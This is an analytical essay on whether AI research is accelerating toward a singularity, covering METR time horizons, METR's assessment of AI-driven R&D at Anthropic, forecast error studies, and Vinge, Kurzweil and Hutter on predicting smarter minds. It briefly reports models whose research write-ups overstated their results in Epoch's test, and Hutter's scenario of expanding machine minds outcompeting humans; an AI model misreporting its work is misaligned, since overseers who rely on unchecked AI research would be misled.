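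In the worked case with b = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fourth doubling should take only 1.5 months. If every improvement requires a newly trained model, and each new model involves a three-month delay, that pace is possible only if each model is several times better than the last. The report predicts that the delays will shrink, and some software improvements don't require a new model at all. In the extreme case, the effective computing power behind AI, which counts better software as well as more hardware, might double every day or so. But the report calls it very unlikely that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, a speed that Yudkowsky allowed for in 2013.

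The loops can also support one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A forecaster who studied only software could therefore find an exponent below zero and miss explosive growth in the system as a whole.

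The 2025 report describes three plausible courses, including a gradual one and a rapid one. In the gradual course, software and chip design can't speed up progress by themselves. Growth starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded chip production. In the rapid course, software improves at least a millionfold within months, which shortens the delays in the other feedback loops before progress slows.

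In the third, bumpy course, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and progress speeds up again later as the chip loops take effect. The curve may have no jumps, but its exponent isn't constant. Fitting the growth equation during the burst would therefore predict infinity much too soon, and fitting it during the slowdown would miss the second acceleration.

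## Has AI's part in AI research bent the trend?

By 2026 AI was doing enough work inside AI companies for people to look for the feedback loop in data. The schools differ on what the data should show. Accelerating change predicts a doubling time that stays constant or, on Kurzweil's fitted curve, takes about 57 years to halve. Yudkowsky expects a break in the trend once AI does the research, followed by ever shorter doubling times if the returns exponent is above zero. The event horizon school makes no prediction because it places the limit on foresight at the threshold.

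A faster trend does not show that the loop has closed, because other things could cause it:

| Cause | What happens to the pace after the break | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Stays high only while computing grows faster than before | Faster growth in the computing used for training |
| A one-time speed-up, such as a new training method | Settles at a new level or falls back | The same break at other companies when they adopt the method |
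| A loop that sustains itself | Keeps rising | AI adds more and more to research as it improves |

These causes can also operate together, which makes it harder to tell them apart.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to do software tasks, with extra money for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defined the length of each task as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) It then gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025, with no time limit.

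A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length refers to human working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes. The review and the newsletter Understanding AI give these figures:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
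| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it revised the estimate after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period, almost the same as before. For models released since 2023, however, the estimate fell from about 165 days to 131, which makes recent progress about a quarter faster than METR had thought. The new figure is just inside the earlier estimate's range of 129 to 211 days.

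The pace since 2023 is therefore about one and a half times the average since 2019. AI's contribution to research can hardly have started this speed-up, since the best model of early 2023 could manage only four-minute tasks. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes it to AI companies starting to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. This training used little of the companies' computing power at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. The post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of the total.

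The newest models also fail relatively few tasks, even in the revised set, so a handful of tasks can decide the best model's score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of METR's November update that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". A test with too few hard tasks could hide further acceleration, and it cannot identify the cause of any acceleration it does show.

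### How much of the research Claude does

The share of AI development that AI carries out is a more direct sign of the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several figures on this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*, a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up from 26 percent six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026.

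These figures exaggerate the effect on research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the count measures quantity, not quality. Speeding up a given piece of code is also unusually easy research to automate, since the model can check immediately whether it has succeeded.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company's research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace of research, Claude must also speed up the work that people lead.

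People may be slowing that work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Yudkowsky assumed a similar limit in his guess about Intel.

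### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined whether this work was speeding up progress. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon to get a similar line. If each point on the index stands for the same proportional gain in ability, a line twice as steep means a doubling time half as long.

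METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
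| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Over one year, Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster. This is strong evidence against more computing power being the main cause.

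METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" about AI's share because it might help other developers. Outsiders can therefore debate the slope of the published scores, but they have to trust METR's judgment about the cause. The 80 percent also depends on METR's guesses about the size of the acceleration and how progress would have gone without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

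Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. This is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rest on Anthropic's data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. That is slightly reassuring, because it means the team was probably not just finding what it hoped to find.

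The result covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely scores on them reflect ability in the wider world. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the data cover a period when people were still part of the feedback loop.

### Why doubling the pace takes more than double the work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning is that progress comes from more training compute and better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. If each had supplied half the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods had supplied two-thirds,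 they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labor if experiments get no extra computing. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in methods, which requires four to nine times as much labor.

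Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs ever more labor to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks the gain in labor may now be about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra also says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible.

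If she is right that the gain in labor must keep growing, a steady doubled pace is already a sign of feedback, because a single jump in research labor would cause a burst of progress that gradually faded. But the fading can be slow. In the equation from the economics of growth, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software had been doubling every year, and a jump in labor doubled its growth rate, that rate would take about 14 months to fall halfway back. METR had about twelve months of data since the break, which is less than that.

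### A new method, a bigger model or a loop

The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025 because of a change in training method that OpenAI had made earlier. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist suggests this in a comment on the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. The best scores on Epoch's public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. That change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025. On this reading, each company had one roughly twofold speed-up, with a fairly constant rate of improvement before and after.

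This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since OpenAI's speed-up would already be part of the earlier trend. METR offers other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The 2024 break also weakens the argument that a lasting speed-up requires growing help from AI. OpenAI's faster pace lasted for a good while, even though AI agents were too weak to do much research at the time. Growing use of reinforcement learning might have sustained that pace. METR's guess about what is causing the current speed-up could still be right, but it depends on the redacted evidence.

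Another possibility is that one large model caused a jump. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a new tier above its earlier Opus models. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well, so some of the apparent doubling could be a single jump.

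If Mythos used an unusually large amount of computing power, the jump may fade as computing returns to its trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, considers this possible but finds, from a rough estimate, that Mythos used about as much computing power as the longer trend would predict. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, the reverse of what METR suggests. As a check, Epoch's independent scores also show the late-2025 break, according to nostalgebraist.

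### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do a whole piece of research by itself. The models had to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper on this method and could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments.

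The best effort, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups also overstated the results, which matters if people are to rely on AI for research they have no time to check.

The test used only one invention, and a different one might have suited the models better. Still, it is good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers in October 2026. It does not contradict METR's finding that AI helps them work much faster. Researchers who leave the programming to AI can try many more of their own ideas in a year, even if the AI would never have thought of any of them. This kind of help can close part of the loop, but people's ideas and attention will limit it.

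The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam took the skeptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). The essay appeared more than five weeks before METR's assessment, but the question in its title is still open after METR's figures. An explosion, in the sense of years of progress in a few months, is much faster than two years of progress in one. A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or just a modest improvement that goes no further.

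### What the data imply about the returns exponent

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers what METR's results change. His earlier report with colleagues gave even odds that software alone could speed up its own progress. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

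A simple formula shows how the stages combine. Suppose that research labor rises as A^m, where A is the quality of AI software. Labor and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's model, and the computing for experiments stays fixed. If λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, the returns exponent is:

b = mλ/2 − β

With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, b is zero when m is 1, so each doubling in quality must more than double the labor for progress to keep speeding up. If m is 2, b is 0.5. If m is 0.5, b is −0.25 and progress slows.

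Davidson now thinks the step from better AI to more labor (m) is much stronger than he had believed, but he has raised his view of the other stages only a little. A doubling in pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the idea that extra labor barely helps, but a shortage of computing could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also points out that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover or use them without more computing. He does not estimate the exponent and thinks the evidence "could still go either way".

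A rough calculation shows how little the scores alone settle. Round METR's estimate up to two years of old progress between October 2025 and October 2026. An initial step, perhaps from a new training method, may have raised the pace before any feedback began. The growth equation then gives these possibilities, if ability means METR's time horizon and the old doubling time was seven months:

| Pace just after the step | Implied returns exponent | Pace in October 2026 | Time from then until the formula reaches infinity |
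|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no step) | 0.67 | 4.9 | About 3 months |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.7 | About 14 months |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Never |

The version with no step ends at almost five times the old pace, well above the threefold pace METR says would not surprise it. So feedback that began from the old pace in October 2025 probably cannot explain all the speed-up. The other two versions both fit, one with feedback that keeps strengthening and one with no feedback after the initial step.

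The exponents in the table describe Anthropic as a whole, whose staff and computing kept growing. Exponents for software alone would be lower, because ideas would still get harder to find without extra people and machines to compensate. The table's exponents also depend on using the time horizon to measure ability. More data would separate the two versions fairly quickly, because by April 2027 the pace would be almost five times the old one with an exponent of 0.25, and still twice the old one with an exponent of zero.

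### Why a faster trend does not refute accelerating change

A faster trend supports the core claim of accelerating change, and even Kurzweil's strong claim could still be true given METR's findings. His fitted curve describes how much computing a dollar buys, whereas METR measured what Anthropic's models can do. Computing could stay exactly on his curve while better training methods made AI improve faster.

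The possible switch to reinforcement learning also resembles the shifts from one technology to the next that Kurzweil describes, so a steep stretch after it would be consistent with his account. If nostalgebraist is right about what caused the break, the break fits accelerating change at least as well as it fits an intelligence explosion.

The data fit the claim of "fair precision" less well. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon in February 2025 gives about 2.7 hours a year later, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until May 2027, so a forecast made little more than two years ahead would have been wrong by 15 months. More elaborate forecasts did not necessarily do better. Lifland and colleagues write that less than three months before METR's report, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance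 of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026.

These misses don't refute the strong claim either. A defender can reply that the forecaster chose the wrong curve, or that one model is too noisy a test. But a claim that smooth curves allow good forecasts is of little use unless someone can pick the right curve beforehand. All of these results also come from a period when people still directed most of the research, while Yudkowsky disagrees with Kurzweil mainly about what happens when people no longer do.

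## Can anyone date an event beyond which prediction fails?

Vinge used a hardware trend to forecast when the threshold would come, but denied that anyone could extend such trends past it. Whether he contradicted himself, and whether the accelerating change school contradicts the event horizon school, depends on whether a forecast is about the period before or after the threshold.

### Dating the threshold

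In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because a deadline such as "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats the prediction, and the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

Besides the hardware trend, Vinge needed an estimate of how much hardware a mind requires. He cites a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe,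 so computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and closing the larger one takes 50. So a disagreement about neurons moves the date from 2007 to 2042, even if everybody agrees about the hardware trend. Vinge thought that with the larger gap there might never be a singularity, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and hardware performance would level off.

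He can date the threshold without forecasting the aftermath, because his estimate relies on facts about chips, brains and human engineers, while what happens afterwards depends on minds that do not exist yet. Similarly, expectant parents can know the date of a birth to within a few weeks without knowing what the child will believe at thirty. The strong event horizon claim is also explicitly about the future after smarter minds appear, so a forecast of when they will appear doesn't contradict it.

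Vinge still expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. A window of 25 years leaves plenty of room for that. In a September 1998 message, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. His first was a very sudden takeoff from finely distributed computer systems. His second was that there would be no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. He was therefore much less sure that the threshold would come than his window suggests on its own.

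Forecasters also have a good reason to follow a trend up to the threshold and then drop it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter remarks that Moore's Law "in a sense predicts its own break-down". If the trend leads to machines that do the research, its original cause, research at human speed, will no longer operate. Hutter expects growth to become much faster at that point, whereas Vinge expected people to stop understanding what was going on. Either of them can use the curve to estimate when it will stop being reliable.

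### Forecasts on both sides

Kurzweil's dated forecasts in *The Six Epochs* and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* begin well before the threshold and continue far beyond it. If machines reach human level in 2029, as he expects, and soon surpass it, they divide like this:

| Forecast | Date | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer has the computing power of a brain | By 2010 | Before the threshold |
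| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | 2023 | Before the threshold |
| A machine passes the Turing test | By the end of 2029 | Close to the threshold |
| One cent buys the computing power of a brain | 2037 | Aftermath |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains | 2049 | Aftermath |
| Machine intelligence is trillions of trillions of times as powerful as human intelligence | By the end of the century | Aftermath |

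Vinge could accept the first three without changing his position. If Kurzweil has good grounds for the last three, they are incompatible with the strong event horizon claim, which is that nobody could have such grounds. They are only in tension with the milder form that Vinge defended in 1998. If the aftermath is harder to understand than earlier periods, a forecaster can still make predictions about it but should allow for larger errors.

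A person could try to hold both strong claims by ending every curve at the threshold. The essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog makes this easier, since its only example of a predictable event is the creation of AI. But the strong claim of accelerating change is about technology in general and has no end date, so this person would be defending a shortened version of it. Kurzweil expects the law of accelerating returns to hold past the threshold, until intelligence has turned nearly all the nearby matter and energy to computing. He then expects intelligence to spread outwards as fast as information can travel.

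Whether a forecast conflicts with the event horizon also depends on when someone builds a smarter-than-human mind. If that doesn't happen until 2060, a forecast for 2049 concerns ordinary engineering and doesn't conflict with Vinge's claim, but the forecast for 2099 still does. A forecaster who can only place the threshold within a twenty-year range is therefore unsure whether the curve still applies during those years.

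### How precision fades without smarter minds

Forecasts become less precise the further ahead they are made, even when human engineers do all the work. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measured how quickly that precision declines. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer parts, solar panels, household appliances and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

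They then tested forecasts on past data. For every possible date in each record, they estimated the trend from only the previous six years of data, extended it up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a drift. Each year the cost falls by the technology's average percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the cost has ended up. Let K be the typical size of a shock, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is:

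error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows in the same direction every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back (τ = m). Beyond that, the misjudged trend adds more error than the shocks.

The actual errors were larger than this formula gives, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond add a term for this persistence, and the corrected formula matches the errors well at nearly every forecast length up to 20 years.

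Transistors make a good example. In the 38 years of data, their cost halved about every 17 months, with a typical yearly shock of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. The corrected formula gives these forecasts, with ranges that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time:

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 percent range | Error as years of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 times cheaper | 3 to 55 times | 3 either way |
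| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | 600 to 820,000 times | 7 either way |
| 73 | 7 × 10^15 times cheaper | 4 × 10^11 to 10^20 times | 19 either way |

In 2099, 73 years after 2026, the top of the forecast range is about 250 million times the bottom, so the forecast is of very little use for predicting the cost of a transistor in that year. It is somewhat more useful for predicting dates, since even this error equals only about 19 years of progress. The forecast loses precision gradually, and there is no year in which it suddenly fails. An event horizon would require a further, abrupt loss of predictability at the threshold, so extreme uncertainty about 2099 is not evidence for one.

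The last row is too optimistic. When Farmer and Lafond included every possible forecast, up to 73 years ahead, their results hardly changed. But only one of the 53 records, the cost of milk in the United States, is long enough to test a forecast of more than 34 years. The formula also assumes that the type of curve is correct, yet Farmer and Lafond mention long-term studies of computers that found faster than exponential growth, which suggests that Moore's Law may be a reasonable approximation for 50 years at most.

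Their choice of technologies probably also makes the method look better than it is. They used the complete records to drop 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, but a real forecaster does not know in advance which technologies will keep improving. Even among the remaining 53, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

Still, this is the best evidence for the accelerating change school's confidence in curves. Some of the trends broke during the period, and the measured forecast errors include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting pointless. But humans did the research before and after every break, so the data support extending a curve up to the threshold but don't show what happens to it there.

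### How the dates have turned out

Kurzweil's early hardware forecasts were fairly good. He estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, and Japan's K computer passed that speed in late 2011, about a year later than he had predicted for supercomputers.

His date for a $1,000 machine with the computing power of a brain slipped further. By the figures in his 2024 book, $1,000 bought only about a twentieth of the computing power he had forecast for 2023. At his more recent doubling time of sixteen months, the machine would arrive in about 2029, five or six years late on a forecast made 18 years ahead. For transistor costs, Farmer and Lafond's method allows an error equivalent to almost seven years at that distance, so this miss is ordinary for a good trend, but it is a poor result for a curve that was supposed to keep getting steeper.

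The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is still unresolved. By late 2026, that date fell within the range of forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.

These forecasts vary widely. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares three of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an AI in 2028 that can take over the coding at an AI company. The median forecast of LEAP, a panel of experts and practiced forecasters, is 2050. LEAP's demanding definition requires AGI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

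Some of this 23-year spread is therefore disagreement about what to call AGI. Lee objects that nobody will be able to score Benaich's forecast without a definition. When Benaich scored his ten predictions from the previous year, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the later dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records on world politics had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18. Todd's own forecasts, made in March 2025 by extending existing trends to the end of 2026, were also too slow. An 18-month comparison cannot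 show whether 2050 is wrong, but LEAP's median comes from the kinds of people whose recent forecasts were too cautious.

If AI already speeds up AI research, extending an older trend will tend to date the threshold too late. The last few years before the threshold may then be harder to forecast than earlier ones, even though human minds are still the smartest.

Vinge's window has four years left. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to the same schedule and called the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. Some people think the singularity has already arrived, at least in part. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says "the threshold has clearly been crossed", after ten days in November in which AI helped prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and produce several other major results.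 The article adds that this is not yet a post-human singularity, since people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

A proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years is good evidence of more than human ability in mathematics. A month earlier, however, Epoch AI had found that leading models could not match a recent human invention in AI research. If machines surpass people in one field after another, the threshold has no exact date, and forecasters may become unable to predict mathematics years before they become unable to predict politics. Vinge's window is wide enough to allow for a gradual transition. His forecast will have been right if most people eventually place the threshold between 2026 and 2030, and wrong if they place it near 2050. Being right would be impressive for a forecast made in 1993, but a 25-year window is hardly the "fair precision" of the strong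 claim.

### A horizon for whom?

Kurzweil quotes Vinge's argument in *The Six Epochs* and replies that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, even after decades of thinking about it. He believes people can think abstractly enough to say something meaningful about life beyond it.

He also says the growth itself has no break. It will seem to have one from within "our currently limited framework", and he stresses "currently" because he expects people to merge with their technology and become vastly smarter. On this view the horizon is like the one at sea, which marks how far a particular person can see and moves when that person does.

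Alexander Chislenko, a commentator in Hanson's 1998 discussion, wanted to rename the singularity the "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, people can cross it at many different points, and its position keeps changing. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they could no longer follow the developments shaping their society.

Vinge granted in September 1998 that a superhuman would see a horizon, but he doubted that someone who passed it would still be the same person. One of his reasons came from computing, where programmers were designing distributed systems whose processes constantly split, move and combine. If some of those processes had at least human ability, he found it hard to describe the result as "one of 'us' just moving along to better things". Anyone who expects an upgrade to let them understand the aftermath is assuming that they will still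 be the same person.

Hutter works out how an accelerating virtual society would look to "insiders", the minds running in it as software, and to "outsiders", the ordinary people watching from the physical world. In one version, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. For a while the outsiders can record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. If the insiders live a thousand times as fast, they live through almost three years in one outside day, and an outsider would need almost three years to watch it at normal speed.

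Eventually the outsiders' recording equipment can't keep up either. They can still measure coarse properties such as heat or statistical patterns, but Hutter doubts they would still connect these with intelligence. He also argues from information theory that an efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise to anyone without the key. A society might therefore look more like noise to outsiders as its intelligence rises.

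Life inside could seem surprisingly normal. If everything speeds up by the same factor, including the insiders' thoughts, they will not notice the acceleration. With a fixed supply of computing, their society would still develop new inventions and fashions, as human societies do. Outsiders who connect their brains to computers cannot share this view for long, because a biological brain can take in only so much. If the artificial part keeps growing, the person gradually becomes an insider and the brain becomes superfluous.

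In Hutter's other version, the computers stop getting more efficient and take over more and more matter. The outsiders must then compete for resources with far more capable minds, which is a much more pressing problem than prediction, and the expansion soon becomes too fast for them to escape.

A horizon of this kind rescues the smooth curve. Growth can continue without any jump while one group of observers loses track of it, so "technology follows a smooth curve" and "people like us cannot follow it" can both be true. It may also rescue some forecasts by insiders. The strong event horizon claim rests on the idea that one must be at least as smart as a mind to know what it will do, and this gives no reason why an enhanced engineer in 2048 could not forecast the computers that equally enhanced colleagues will build in 2049. (If each generation is smarter than the last, the engineer will have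 a horizon too, only further on.)

Kurzweil's reply doesn't justify forecasts that people make now. He published his figures for 2049 and the end of the century in 2005, when he was an outsider in Hutter's sense. Later minds' ability to predict more can't give him grounds he lacked when he wrote. Even if the break appears only from a limited human point of view, everyone now extrapolating curves has that point of view. Kurzweil therefore concedes most of what the event horizon school wants on this point.

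Only his claim about abstraction remains. If it is true, the aftermath is not absolutely unpredictable, and the strong event horizon claim is false. But "meaningful statements" are far less precise than dated figures. Hutter likewise thinks some general aspects of the aftermath may be predictable. His outsiders measure coarse properties only as events unfold, which is easier than forecasting them decades ahead.

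Kurzweil's curve also has a problem with its unit, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys. Farmer and Lafond regard the lack of stable units as a problem throughout technological forecasting, because a television set from one decade is a different product from one made in the next. A figure for 2099 depends on dollars still existing and somebody still selling computing for them. Hutter's outsiders could probably still measure the heat coming off the machines, but the computing might have no price.

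## What can be predicted about minds smarter than ours?

The intelligence explosion school predicts that minds will keep getting smarter until they reach physical limits. This is much vaguer than a forecast of the price of computing in 2099, but it covers the same period. Almost all of the explosion happens after the first superhuman mind appears. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, as the strong event horizon claim in the essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog holds, nobody can say that intelligence will keep rising, because the first superhuman mind might stop improving after a week for a reason no human would think of.

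If the strong event horizon claim is true, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but no one could have a sound reason to expect it. Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky all give reasons to expect one, and if even one of those reasons is sound, the claim is false.

The claim that we can predict "absolutely" nothing about the world after superhuman minds arrive conflicts with the event horizon school's own core claim. Saying that the future will differ in kind from the present is already a prediction. Someone who could predict nothing could not rule out that a superhuman mind might prefer to keep the world much as it found it.

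### The move and the win

The strong event horizon claim rests on the comparison with Deep Blue. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play that move.
2. That person would play chess as well as Deep Blue.
3. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can always predict its moves.
4. So the future after the arrival of smarter minds is absolutely unpredictable.

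The first three steps are sound as long as the word "always" stays in, because a beginner can predict what Deep Blue will do when its king is in check and it has only one legal move. A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, asks whether a person could also predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. This isn't really an exception, because a person who followed the program correctly would be playing at Deep Blue's level, but very slowly.

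The fourth step is the mistake, since it goes from exact moves to everything about the future. Chess players routinely predict results without predicting moves. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, gives the stronger player's expected score in a game as:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Points the weaker player can expect from 1,000 games |
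|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1 |

As the stronger player's rating lead grows, the weaker player finds the moves harder to predict but the result easier to predict. Deep Blue's match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, is a poor illustration of this because Deep Blue won by only 3½ points to 2½. By the formula, that score corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points, so the result was hard to predict too. An amateur rated 1,300 points below Deep Blue could have predicted the result confidently, expecting about one draw in 900 games and losses in the rest.

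The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives an even more lopsided example. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, makes moves that the best human players can't explain. The writer would still bet their life savings that it could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters working together before it lost one.

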